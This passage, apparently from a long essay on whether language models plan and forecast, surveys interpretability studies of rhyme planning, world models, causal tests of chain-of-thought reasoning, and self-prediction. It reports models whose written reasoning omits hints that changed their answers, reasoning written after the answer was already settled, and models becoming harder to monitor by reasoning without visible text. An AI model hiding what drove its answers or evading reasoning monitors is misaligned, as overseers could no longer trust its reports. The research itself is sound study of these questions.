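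Such averages over ordinary text could easily hide planning in the few places where it matters. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) found that how far ahead a model plans depends on the task. In text generated from grammar rules, the model's calculations before each token mainly carried information about the next few tokens. In a path-finding task, they carried considerable information about much later tokens, even when the model had been trained only to predict the next one.

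### The carrot and the rabbit

Rhyme is a convenient test of anticipation because a poet can either choose a line's last word in advance or improvise until the line is nearly over. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model released in 2024, completes a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

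The researchers expected the model to improvise the rhyme. They used a set of 30 million features to trace what influenced the last word, and found that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the second line began. The features for "rabbit" also promoted features that are active before phrases such as "like a", so they helped to shape the words leading up to the rhyme.

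The researchers then altered the model's features. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model tended to end the line with "habit" and changed the words leading up to it. They also injected a feature for "green", taken from another poem, and the model followed a first line about moonlight with "Upon the meadow's verdant green". In the carrot poem, suppressing the two rhymes and injecting "green" changed the last word only when done at the line break.

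This is very close to the alteration test for whether a system uses a model. An inner state corresponds to a word several tokens ahead, and changing that state changes both the word and the ones before it. When a model writes towards "rabbit", its intention is also an estimate of how the line will end, and acting on the intention helps make the estimate true. One could object, as with the arrows in Sokoban, that the state is an intention and not a forecast, but the foresight criterion does not require the forecast event to be independent of the forecast.

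The evidence is narrower than the example suggests. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they studied, either because their method missed some or because the model does not always plan. They also acknowledge that their case studies are ones where the tracing method worked, and that it gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

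### Rhymes in other models

Anthropic has not released the model, so outside researchers cannot repeat the experiment exactly and have tried simpler methods on open models. In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models with 1 to 32 billion weights. They averaged a model's internal numbers over 85 first lines with one rhyme, did the same for another rhyme, and added the difference between the averages to the model's internal numbers while it read a new first line. When they added it at the last word of that line, the model usually produced the new rhyme about as often as it normally rhymes.

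This would happen without any planning. A poet who misremembered the first line as ending in "night" would rhyme with "night", even if they improvised until the last moment. The words in between are better evidence of planning. Maar and colleagues removed the first line and the last word of the second, and asked the model to fill the gap. In every model, words with the intended rhyme came up more often than expected by chance, which suggests that the line had been leading up to them. Meaning could explain part of this effect, since a shift towards "light" and "night" may produce a line about brightness that naturally ends in "light".

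Hanna and Ameisen found little such preparation in Qwen-3. Near the end of a couplet's second line, the larger models retrieve the rhyme sound from the end of the first. Altering the rhyme features there produced the new rhyme at most about 40% of the time, while the unaltered models rhymed correctly about 60% of the time. But the altered second lines led up to the new rhyme no better than the original ones did. That looks more like finding a rhyme late than writing towards a word chosen in advance.

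A line break is a better place to test for a plan, because it comes after the word to be rhymed and before the new line. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) trained probes to predict the upcoming rhyme word at the line break. The probes did well in the largest Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models, although the word was on average eight tokens away. In ordinary text, similar probes predicted a token eight places ahead no better than guessing from token frequency.

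They then replaced the model's internal numbers at the line break with those from a poem with a different rhyme. This changed the rhyme only in Gemma-3-27B, where five attention heads carry most of the rhyme information from the last word to the line break. The other models also had the information at the line break, so a probe alone would have suggested a plan in them too, but they kept using the copy at the last word.

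Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, made a similar replacement in a small model, Gemma 2 2B, using pairs of poems that differed only in the word to be rhymed. The replacement had almost no effect on the rhyme. In a separate experiment, Jacopin injected a feature for a word such as "around" at the line break, and the new line began with that word in 703 of 720 samples. A typical line was "Around the beach he soon found out", which kept the original rhyme. The injection was strong enough to change the next token but had no lasting influence on the end of the line.

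| Study | Model | What the researchers changed at the line break | Lines that took the new ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Features for a planned word | 70%, in 25 poems |
| Ma and Rui | Gemma-3-27B | All internal numbers in the best single layer | 63% |
| Ma and Rui | Qwen3-32B, Llama-3.1-70B | All internal numbers in any single layer | Almost none |
| Jacopin | Gemma 2 2B | All internal numbers in every layer | 0.9%, against 0.3% without the change |

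Size helps but does not fully explain the results, since Llama-3.1-70B is much larger than Gemma-3-27B. Gemma's result is also weaker evidence of a forecast than Claude's. At the line break, Gemma might represent only the requirement to rhyme with "night", which is a goal rather than a forecast, whereas Claude had features for particular words. Leading models of late 2026 are far more capable than any of these, so the negative results do not show that current models improvise their rhymes.

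### Choosing a token for what it leads to

The rhyme experiments also count against the sceptic's last premise, since Claude chose "like a" partly because of "rabbit". Ordinary training encourages this only indirectly, because it rewards a token for being what a person would have written, whether or not it leads to a good continuation.

Reinforcement learning changes this, because the reward is for the whole answer and affects the probability of every token in it. Suppose that 90% of replies to vague questions in the training text answer immediately, and 10% first ask what the person means. If immediate answers satisfy 30% of people and asking first satisfies 80%, a model that imitates the text satisfies

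0.9 × 30% + 0.1 × 80% = 35%

Reinforcement learning would push the model towards always asking the question, which satisfies 80%. The first token of the question is then an action that training has selected for its later results, including how another person responds.

Training a model for the results of its outputs does not mean that it forecasts those results. The model might ask its question out of habit, just as the heating timer starts at five. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that reinforcement learning puts more pressure on models to plan. In ordinary training, a model that wrongly favours "a" before "accountant" never has to continue from its mistake, because the training text supplies "an", whereas a model that learns from its own writing does. They did not test this conjecture. Maar and colleagues found more signs of planning in models further trained to follow instructions than in the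 versions without that training, which fits the conjecture but does not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

### Boards, streets and orbits

Even a model that looks ahead might be predicting only patterns of words, with no model of the things they describe. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) tested this with Othello, a board game in which players place discs on an 8-by-8 board and turn over their opponent's. A network learned to continue lists of moves without being given the rules or a picture of the board. A probe could still read the state of the board from the network's internal numbers. When the researchers changed those numbers to match a different board position, the network's predicted moves changed to fit that position.

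The probe had to be fairly complex, so it might have been computing some of the board state itself. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) showed that a very simple probe is enough if it classifies pieces as "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that the network keeps track of the board as the game goes on.

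Legal moves alone would be poor evidence that a language model has an internal model of a game. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a game in which players drop discs into seven columns until every column is full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that ignores the board and picks columns at random will make a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

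"Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model" proposed a stricter test, which checks whether a network allows the same continuations after different histories that lead to the same situation. Its networks learned from directions for taxi rides in Manhattan, such as "east, north, north". One was trained on routes that allowed for varying traffic. Its preferred next turn was almost always legal, and a probe could read the taxi's current intersection with 92% accuracy. But when two routes reached the same intersection with the same destination, the network often allowed different turns afterwards, and it scored only 0.05 out of 1 on the test. A map reconstructed from another network's directions contained streets that could not exist.

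This matters when something unexpected happens. The traffic network normally gave a valid route 96% of the time. When the researchers replaced 1% of its turns with the legal turn it assigned the lowest probability, the figure fell to 64%, and at 10% to 4%. A network trained on random wanderings did much better, still giving valid routes 97% of the time when random legal turns replaced half of its own.

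Similarly, an Othello network trained on championship games failed the stricter test, while one trained on artificially generated games did well and coped with unexpected moves. A defender of next-token prediction could therefore attribute the failures to narrow data, because expert players and taxi drivers rarely encounter the situations that would reveal the whole structure. But passing the test does not guarantee a unified model. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) cites earlier work that found the Othello network's model of the board to be fragmented.

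In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested what a network carries over to a new task. They trained a network on ten million simulated solar systems until it predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly, then trained it further to predict the force on each planet. Under Newton's law, that force is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance. The formulas that best fitted the network's predictions were nonsensical and differed from one sample of solar systems to another. When networks trained on Othello games had to reconstruct the board, the boards they produced were often wrong but still had the right set of legal moves. The networks had apparently kept only as much information about the board as they needed to predict the next move.

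A defender can answer that predicting orbits does not require forces, since Kepler predicted them accurately from ellipses before Newton. The force test also depends on a planet's mass, and the positions in the training data carry very little information about it. A heavier planet feels a stronger pull but is harder to move, so its path is almost the same as a lighter planet's. Missing information does not explain the errors in Othello, where the moves determine the board completely.

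Craik's definition requires a model to match its object only in the respects that matter at the moment. The orbit network can therefore contain a good model of planetary motion and a useless one of gravity. A system with an incoherent street map can likewise have foresight, since the criterion does not require an accurate model, but its foresight will be useful in fewer situations.

A coherent map would not prove foresight either. The Othello probes read the current board, and a network could track that perfectly while predicting only the next move. To find a longer forecast, researchers would have to look for a representation of the board several moves ahead, alter it, and see whether the network's present move changes.

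## Written reasoning before an answer

Researchers have to search a network's internal numbers to find a forecast inside it. Many language models now also write forecasts in plain words, because developers train them to reason at length before they answer. Anyone can read and edit this written reasoning, also called chain of thought, but it is harder to establish whether its forecasts affect what the model does.

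### Rewarding the answer

Developers start with a model that already predicts text and follows instructions, and give it problems whose answers a program can check, such as equations. In each round of training, the model writes intermediate text and then an answer, the program checks the answer, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to raise the probability of text that led to correct answers (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, *Beyond Semantics*, 2025).

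Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a problem and three end correctly. Training makes the tokens in those three attempts more likely, including the reasoning. If one attempt contained two mistakes that cancelled out, training reinforces the mistakes too. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025) stresses that such training usually ignores the content of the intermediate text. When DeepSeek's model R1 wrote "aha" partway through a solution, its developers presented this as a sudden realisation. But the model could have produced the word without realising anything, because "aha" often comes before a correction in the human writing it learned from.

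### Why writing helps

A network has a fixed number of layers, so it can carry out only a limited number of steps in a row before it outputs a token. Later layers can read what earlier layers computed for previous tokens, but the last layer's result can return to the first layer only as a written token. Writing out intermediate steps therefore allows a longer chain of computation, as Mouseli and Moayedi note in *Computation, Not Memory* (2026).

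Suppose the task is to start with 7 and, five times over, double the number and subtract 3. A network that could do only one round per token would have to guess if it answered immediately. If it writes down each result, it can read the last one and do the next round, writing 11, 19, 35, 67 and 131. If someone changes the 19 to 18 before the network continues, it will write 33, 63 and 123, because the written numbers are part of the calculation.

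### A plan and four tests

*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) gives an example of a written plan from a model that was configuring a mail server. Its developers had first trained it to predict how computer systems respond to commands. Its reasoning went roughly as follows:

1. One option is to add a rule about where to send the messages.
2. That will not work by itself, because the server rejects unknown recipients before it looks at such rules.
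3. So the rule is not enough.
4. The thing to change is the list of known recipients.

Before the extra training, the model had predicted that the server would apply the rules first, and it kept trying things until it ran out of time. Its behaviour seems to follow its prediction in both cases. But the training changed the whole model, so the comparison cannot show that the prediction caused the change in behaviour.

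It is unclear whether step 2 determined the choice in step 4. The model might have changed the list without it, and step 2 might just be the sort of argument that people post in help forums before recommending that fix. Or a forecast in the network's internal numbers might have determined the choice, and the text only reported it. The model would then meet the foresight criterion, but not because of what it wrote.

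Four tests can help to answer the question.

| Test | If the written forecast settles the choice | If the text only sounds like deliberation |
|---|---|---|
| Change step 2 to say that the rule will work, and let the model continue | It adds the rule | It still changes the list |
| Delete the reasoning | It often chooses worse | It chooses as before |
| Replace the reasoning with dots | It often chooses worse | It chooses as before |
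| Let the server respond differently from the forecast | It writes a new forecast and changes its plan | It carries on with the old plan |

Deleting the written reasoning is less informative than altering it, because if the choice stays the same after a deletion, the model may have made the forecast internally.

### Cutting and corrupting the reasoning

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) ran early versions of these tests on a model with 175 billion weights. They used eight sets of multiple-choice questions and collected 100 samples of reasoning for each question. They cut the reasoning off after each sentence and asked for an answer, or inserted a mistake into one sentence and let the model rewrite the rest.

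In one problem, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four, so 7.2% of the population own at least four. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in the model's written reasoning, the model went on to calculate 6%. That was not among the options, and the model chose 4.67% instead of the correct 7.2%.

The table gives results for four of the sets. The last two columns show how often the answer changed, averaged over the places where the researchers cut the text or inserted the mistake.

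| Questions | Correct without reasoning | Correct with reasoning | Changed by cutting | Changed by a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra word problems | 28% | 43% | 44% | 52% |
| Logic from a civil service exam | 42% | 43% | 26% | 31% |
| Choosing how a text continues | 71% | 66% | 12% | 23% |
| Easy school science | 96% | 96% | 2% | 7% |

The model's answers depended on its written reasoning for algebra, but hardly at all for easy science. On the logic questions, the reasoning often changed the answer but hardly improved accuracy. Replacing the reasoning with rows of dots gave no benefit, and rewording it made little difference. On seven of the eight question sets, a model with 13 billion weights changed its answer after reasoning more often than the larger model did, presumably because the larger model could answer more questions directly.

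Tests that corrupt a model's written reasoning can mislead. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) argues that a model reading finished reasoning mostly follows the answer stated in it, regardless of the earlier steps. If an experimenter altered the forecast in step 2 of the mail server plan but left the answer in step 4, the model would probably still change the list. This would not show that the forecast had no effect, because it might have led the model to write step 4. When Lanham and colleagues tested the effect of inserted mistakes, they avoided this problem by having the model rewrite everything after the mistake.

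### Files that lock and unlock

Mouseli and Moayedi applied such tests to agents that act. Their agent had to move unlocked log files into an archive without touching locked ones. A background program occasionally announced that it had switched a file's lock, but not whether the file was now locked. The agent could always work this out from the record of past events. When Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, reasoned before each command, about 2% of its attempts to move or delete a file broke the rule, compared with 23% when it didn't reason.

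The researchers then took 400 saved situations for each of two models and varied only the text before the next command.

| Text before the command | Qwen3-8B: attempts that broke the rule | Qwen3.5-9B: attempts that broke the rule |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 40% |
| Dots | 47% | 40% |
| Reasoning from a different episode | 82% | 40% |
| Accurate table of every file's lock and location | 32% | 16% |
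| The model's own reasoning | 6% | 4% |

Dots alone would be a weak control, because a model may fail to use text it has never been trained on. But reasoning from another episode is fluent and familiar, and it did not help either, so the content specific to this situation must have mattered. The accurate table helped less than the model's own reasoning, so the reasoning evidently connected the facts to a decision as well as recovering them.

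In the clearest test, the researchers swapped the reasoning between paired situations that differed only in whether one file was locked. Qwen3-8B never moved the locked file in 114 pairs when it had its own reasoning, but moved it in 43 when given reasoning written for the unlocked version. With that same reasoning, it moved the file in 45 pairs when the file really was unlocked, so the action followed the text almost regardless of the facts. But changing only the sentences about the lock altered the move in one pair. The model apparently acted on the reasoning's conclusion, as *The Last Word Often Wins* would predict.

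This is good evidence that written deliberation can control an action, but less direct evidence about forecasts, because the agent mostly had to work out the present state of the locks. A more direct test would change only a predicted result and let the model write its own conclusion.

### Reasoning from the wrong maze

Valmeekam and colleagues ran the experiment that best supports the idea that the text is imitation. They trained small networks from scratch to find routes through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. Some networks learned only from solutions. Others also learned from the step-by-step records of A\*, a standard search algorithm, and wrote out similar records before each route. For a third group, the researchers shuffled the records so that each maze came with the record of an unrelated one.

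| Training text | Mazes solved | Correct routes preceded by a valid search record |
|---|---|---|
| Routes only | 10.0% | Not applicable |
| Routes with matching search records | 79.9% | 97.7% |
| Routes with records from other mazes | 83.3% | 0% |

The meaningless records helped as much as the meaningful ones. Reinforcement learning did not make the records meaningful. For a network trained on matching records from cave-like mazes, it raised the share of such mazes solved from 56% to 89%, but the share of correct routes with a valid record fell from 81% to 43%. The researchers suggest that a consistent pattern in the intermediate text matters more than its meaning.

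It is unclear how an irrelevant search record could help, but the extra tokens may have given the network time for internal calculations about the real maze. Dots did not help the models in the other experiments, but those models had not been trained to use them, whereas these networks had trained on 500,000 examples of irrelevant records. If this explanation is right, the networks may have looked ahead in their internal calculations rather than in the text.

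The result shows that intermediate text can be useful without meaning what it appears to mean, but not that reasoning models in general ignore the meaning of what they write. Using the content of the records would not have helped the networks in the third group, because it never had anything to do with the maze. Qwen3-8B behaved differently when the researchers swapped its reasoning, and the same test can be run on any model whose text can be edited. How much a model relies on the content of its text also changes with training. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) compared how Olmo-3 added numbers at different stages of its training. Suppressing the passages about carrying digits disrupted the fully trained version more than suppressing randomly chosen passages did.

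### Sentences that steer and sentences that follow

Even when reasoning as a whole affects an answer, most of its sentences may not. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) examined 20 solutions by a model with 14 billion weights to ten hard mathematics problems, averaging 144 sentences each. For each sentence, they had the model finish the solution 100 times with the sentence in place and 100 times starting just before it. They compared the two sets of answers, leaving out runs in which the model replaced the sentence with one that meant the same thing.

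Sentences that set out a plan or reconsidered an earlier step changed the final answer most. Calculations changed it less, because the plan had already determined most of them. One problem asked how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model began by reasoning that each of the five digits needs four binary digits, which made multiplying to get 20 almost inevitable. Deciding to check the number's size would have more influence, since the number is 419,430 in decimal, which lies between 2¹⁸ and 2¹⁹, so it has 19 binary digits.

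One would expect this pattern if the model were deliberating, since a person's decision to try another approach also matters more than the arithmetic that follows. But planning is different from forecasting, and Bogdan and colleagues did not separate sentences that predict a result from sentences that only propose a method.

Sometimes a model has its answer before it writes out its reasoning. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict the final answers of two large models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS, from their internal numbers while they were still reasoning. They also had another model read the written reasoning and report when it indicated an answer. On questions that mainly tested recall, the probe could often identify the answer from the beginning, long before the model reading the text could. On graduate-level science questions, the two improved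 together, at almost the same rate for DeepSeek-R1. Stopping the reasoning once the probe was confident reduced token use by up to 80% on the recall questions but only 30% on the science questions, with similar accuracy.

Phrases that signal a change of mind appeared almost only in responses where the probe also found a large shift in the model's confidence. An "aha" can therefore accompany a real change, but it does not prove one in any particular case. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) examined answers that a model settles on before it writes anything. Altering the internal numbers that encoded such an answer changed the answer the model later gave, so those numbers helped determine it.

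### When the world disagrees

A forecast should stop guiding behaviour when events contradict it. Mouseli and Moayedi tested something similar by letting Qwen3-8B keep a note such as "beta.log is unlocked" and then announcing that the lock had switched. When the model acted without fresh reasoning, it moved the newly locked file in 31 of 75 cases, compared with 10 when it had no notes. With fresh reasoning, it still did so in 21. In all 21 cases, the same file had switched before, and the model's reasoning ended in the wrong conclusion that it was unlocked. In a repeat of the test, labelling each announcement with its place in the sequence cut the errors from 26 to 13.

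Models playing the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 corrected themselves more often. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026) counted 593 wrong conclusions about how the games worked in 119 successful runs, and the models later corrected 451 of them (76%). The rate across all runs is probably lower, because a run in which the model left a serious mistake uncorrected was less likely to succeed and be counted.

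Agents can also overlook a surprise completely. *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (Engländer, Althammer and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in environments that contained complete solutions to their tasks. In one environment, more than 90% of attempts brought up documentation for a command that returned the solution, but fewer than 7% used the command. The researchers concluded that agents look for the information they expect and rarely change their strategy because of what they find. Some agents might have considered using the solution cheating, but a person who found such a command would probably still mention it.

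### What the reasoning leaves out

Other experiments test whether the written reasoning mentions everything that influenced the answer. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a suggestion that the user favoured a particular answer. When a hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the reasoning mentioned it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of those cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

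Young repeated the test with 12 models with public weights, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The rate at which the models mentioned hints that had changed their answers ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. A keyword count found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning but only 28.6% of the final answers. Three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart, so the figures depend on the method used.

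These results are a good reason not to treat the reasoning as a full explanation, but they provide little evidence about whether a forecast in it had an effect. Someone may take an umbrella both because the sky looks dark and because a partner suggested it, and mention only the sky. Their explanation is incomplete, but the forecast of rain still contributed to the decision. In the same way, a written forecast can control an agent's next command even if the text omits a hint that also influenced that command.

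Agreement between a model's written reasoning and its actions also does not prove that the reasoning guided the actions. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) estimated models' beliefs once from their reasoning and once from the experiments they chose, and the two estimates agreed well. We would expect this agreement if the reasoning guided the choices, but also if the same internal process produced both the reasoning and the choices.

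### Copying deliberation and doing it

Models learned to write forecasts from people who wrote them, but where a habit came from does not determine what it does now. A beginner at chess may at first repeat a coach's "if I take the pawn, the queen takes back" without understanding it, and later use the same words to reject bad moves. A model is deliberating, and not only imitating deliberation, if a changed forecast would change its choice. By this test, Qwen3-8B's reasoning about the locked files comes close to deliberation, while much of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning about questions it can answer from memory looks like imitation.

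An agent whose written forecast determines its next command meets the foresight criterion. The foresight belongs to the network and its text together, because the text does nothing by itself and the network may be unable to make the forecast without it, just as a person may need paper to work out a sum. Unlike the farmer who relies on a radio forecast, the agent wrote the text itself and keeps it in its input, so the combined system contains its predictive model.

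This arrangement may be less common in newer models. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that recent models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that better pretraining, the initial training on text, improves a model's unwritten reasoning. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tested 14 models on 43 benchmarks without letting them write any reasoning, to find a lower bound on how much they can work out that way.

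If a model stops writing forecasts and performs just as well, it may be making them internally, as Claude did when it chose a rhyme before writing the line. Or training may have turned the results of earlier deliberation into a fixed response, as in an explicit controller that looks up stored answers. Researchers would have to alter the model's internal states to find out which it was.

### People who give the wrong reason

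People also misreport why they act. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers picked the best of four pairs of stockings. The pairs were identical, yet about 40% of people chose the one furthest to the right and 12% the one furthest to the left. They said they had chosen based on quality. Nobody mentioned the position, and when the researchers asked about it, nearly everyone denied that it had affected their choice. Psychologists call such sincere but mistaken explanations confabulation.

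This doesn't show that shoppers lack foresight. A shopper may well have bought the right-hand pair because she expected it to last longer, without knowing that its position had produced that expectation. Similarly, a hint can lead a language model to reasoning that then determines its answer.

The comparison is imperfect because the shoppers gave their reasons after choosing, while a model's written reasoning comes before its answer and is part of the input that produces it. The reasoning can therefore influence the answer even when it explains it poorly. A model asked to explain an answer it has already given is more like the shoppers. Its explanation can't have influenced that answer, and may be wrong even if the model used a forecast to choose it.

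## Models that include the agent itself

People may be able to predict their own choices even when they cannot explain them. Someone may not know why they find it hard to get up, but still expect to switch off any alarm within reach and go back to sleep. They act on that prediction the night before by putting the alarm clock on the far side of the bedroom.

Rosen's definition of an anticipatory system allows the predictive model to be a model of the system itself. A self-inclusive model predicts, among other things, the agent's own future choices or the changes that others will make to it. The controllers in the Indiana house predicted how the house would respond to heat, but not how they would reset their own objectives the next day or whether someone would unplug them. An agent that can predict such things can plan around its own weaknesses. It can also predict its surroundings better,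 since its later actions will change them.

### Modelling one's own modelling

A complete self-model has to include itself, which starts a regress. Chrisley derives the regress from two plausible principles. If a certain equation is the best model that we can have of a system, then the best model the system can have of itself has the same structure. And a model of a process with several parts needs a model of each part. In his equation, the next state of the system depends on its present state, its forecast and its input. Its forecast of itself, *S**, must therefore have the form

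*S** = *F**(*S**, *S***, *I**)

where *S*** is the system's forecast of its own forecast. That forecast needs *S****, and so on.

Storage also limits self-models. Suppose a machine has 1,000 switches and uses 100 of them for its self-model. The machine can be in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ states but the model in only 2¹⁰⁰, so the model cannot have a different state for each state of the machine. A program can contain its own complete code, which is much shorter than a list of everything it might do. But if it predicts its next answer by running that code, the copy will start another copy, and no copy will ever finish. Fields, Glazebrook and Levin (2024) prove more generally, in *Principled Limitations on Self-Representation for Generic Physical Systems*, that improving the component that monitors a system cannot give that component a complete representation of the whole.

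Partial models avoid the regress by leaving things out. Chrisley considers only systems that predict their next state from their present state and expected input, without modelling their own forecasts. The person with the alarm clock needs to know only one fact about tomorrow morning. But leaving the forecast out of the model matters when the forecast affects what the agent will do.

### Forecasts that change the choice

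In 1950 the philosopher Karl Popper argued that no physical predictor can fully predict its own future states, even in a world without chance. Fink's *Indeterminacy of a Free Choice* traces the argument to a series of preliminary predictions, each of which has to take account of the effects of the one before. Predicting someone else can raise the same difficulty. Takács's *One Approach to the Necessary Conditions of Free Will* explains that once the other person learns about the predictor, their behaviour depends on the predictor's, so the predictor has to predict itself.

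The neuroscientist Donald MacKay applied a similar argument to human choices. In *Man as a Mechanism* (1960), he imagined a scientist who writes a perfect description of someone's brain and shows it to them. If the description concerns the brain's control of breathing, the excitement of reading it may change the breathing. The scientist can allow for this in advance and write a description that becomes accurate when the person reads it. But MacKay thought this was impossible for the part of the brain that takes in the description, because believing the description would change that part and make the description out of date.

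Fink objects that a forecast might already include the effects of hearing it. Suppose a fitness app tells its owner how likely they are to go for a run today, and the owner makes less effort when the app sounds confident:

chance of running = 0.9 − forecast/2

| Forecast the app announces | Chance that the owner runs |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 |
| 0.4 | 0.7 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.4 |

Only a forecast of 0.6 comes true, so it is a fixed point, like the solution to Rosen's circular equations. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) recounts how the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, proved in 1954 that such a forecast exists whenever the outcome depends continuously on the forecast. On a square graph with forecasts along the bottom and outcomes up the side, any unbroken line from the left edge to the right meets the diagonal,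 where the two are equal.

*Performative Prediction*, by Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), brought this problem into machine learning. They call a prediction performative if it influences what it predicts, and a model performatively stable if it is the best model for the data that its own use produces. They also proved conditions under which repeated retraining leads to a stable model. Suppose the app first announces 0.8, sees its owner run half the time, and changes its forecast to 0.5. The next forecasts are 0.65 and 0.575, and the distance from the stable forecast of 0.6 halves each time. If the chance of a run were 1 minus the forecast, the app would alternate between 0.8 and 0.2 forever, although a forecast of 0.5 would be correct.

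A different learning rule can solve this. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that a learning algorithm reaches stability if, on average over the long run, it does no worse than the best single model chosen in hindsight.

Fixed points show that an agent can sometimes hear a true forecast of its own choice, but MacKay (1970) argues in *Scientific Beliefs about Oneself* that the agent is not logically committed to believing it. He contrasts such forecasts with the date of an eclipse, which anyone who accepts the theory and the data is logically committed to accepting. The forecast that the app's owner has a 0.6 chance of running is true only if they believe it. If they privately believed the chance was 0.2, it would be 0.8.

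### Defying every forecast

If an agent always does the opposite of what it hears, any forecast it hears will be wrong. Takács imagines a superintelligent predictor in front of a box with a red bulb and a blue bulb. At 11:59 the predictor must press a button to show which bulb will light at noon, and a simple circuit then lights the other one. The predictor will be wrong even if it knows every law of nature and exactly how the circuit works. Announcing a probability does not help if the circuit lights the blue bulb whenever the stated chance of blue is below a half, and the red bulb otherwise. The actual chance of blue is then 1 in the first case and 0 in the second, so it never equals the stated chance.

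The box can defy a forecast only if the predictor reveals it. A silent observer could work out that the predictor will press blue and the red bulb will light. Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, explains that the predictor fails because its own prediction is among the causes of what it predicts. The box therefore needs no free will, and its behaviour is no evidence against determinism.

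Randomness can solve this problem in some cases. *Reflective Oracles* (2015) describes an imaginary device that answers questions about programs which can themselves consult it, and that may answer at random. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) describes a program that queries the device about which of two outputs the program is more likely to produce, then produces the other. The device must give each answer half the time. The program then produces each output half the time, so neither output is more likely and neither answer is wrong. Random answers would not help with the box of bulbs, because it responds to the stated probability itself.

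### Decisions as predictions

Other questions are the opposite, in that any answer will be true. Ismael's example is a machine that must display its answer to the question "What are you about to display?" She regards decisions as similar. When someone settles what they will decide, any answer they give is correct, so they can choose the one whose consequences they prefer. This explains the difference between "I'm going to be sick" and "I'm going for a walk", a contrast she takes from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. Both are about the speaker's future, but only the second helps bring about what it predicts.

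A forecaster who can choose between several true forecasts has a similar freedom, which can be harmful. Suppose customers will take their money out of a bank if they expect it to fail. A forecast of a 95% chance of failure and one of a 50% chance might each prove correct if announced. A common scoring method penalises the square of the error, which gives a true forecast of *p* an average penalty of *p*(1 − *p*). That is 0.25 for the 50% forecast but only 0.05 for the 95% forecast, so a forecaster who cared only about accuracy would choose the 95% forecast and help to ruin the bank. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this steering, as opposed to learning. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) proposes training methods that treat the outcome as fixed while they improve the forecast. These methods still lead to a true forecast, but which one depends on arbitrary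 details such as the starting point.

An agent's forecast of its own choice can also be evidence about what others will do. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) develops a theory of agents that predict their own actions along with everything else. Suppose two copies of a program each choose whether to cooperate. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points, and if both refuse, each gets 1. If only one cooperates, it gets 0 and the other gets 5. A program that takes the other's choice as given will refuse, since refusing earns more points whatever the other does. If it instead expects its copy to choose as it does, it compares 3 with 1 and cooperates. If the two choices match with probability *q*, cooperating has an expected value of 3*q* and refusing 5 − 4*q*, so cooperating is better when *q* is above 5/7.

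Many philosophers reject this reasoning because one program's choice does not cause the other's. Meulemans and colleagues defend it for agents that are part of the world they predict. The two sides disagree about how an agent should use a forecast of its own behavior, not about whether it can have one.

### A robot that worked out its own shape

In 2006 Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson described a four-legged robot that learned a model of its own body. The robot moved its joints, measured how its body tilted, and generated several candidate models of how its parts fit together. For its next movement, it chose the one for which the models' predictions differed most, since the result would rule out the most models. Once it had a good model, it tried out ways of walking in simulation and used the best one. When the researchers removed part of a leg, the robot revised its model and found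 a new way to walk.

This robot meets the foresight criterion when it chooses a gait, because a different self-model would lead it to choose a different gait. Its model covers only its body, so it avoids the regress of having to predict its own modelling.

### Language models that predict their own answers

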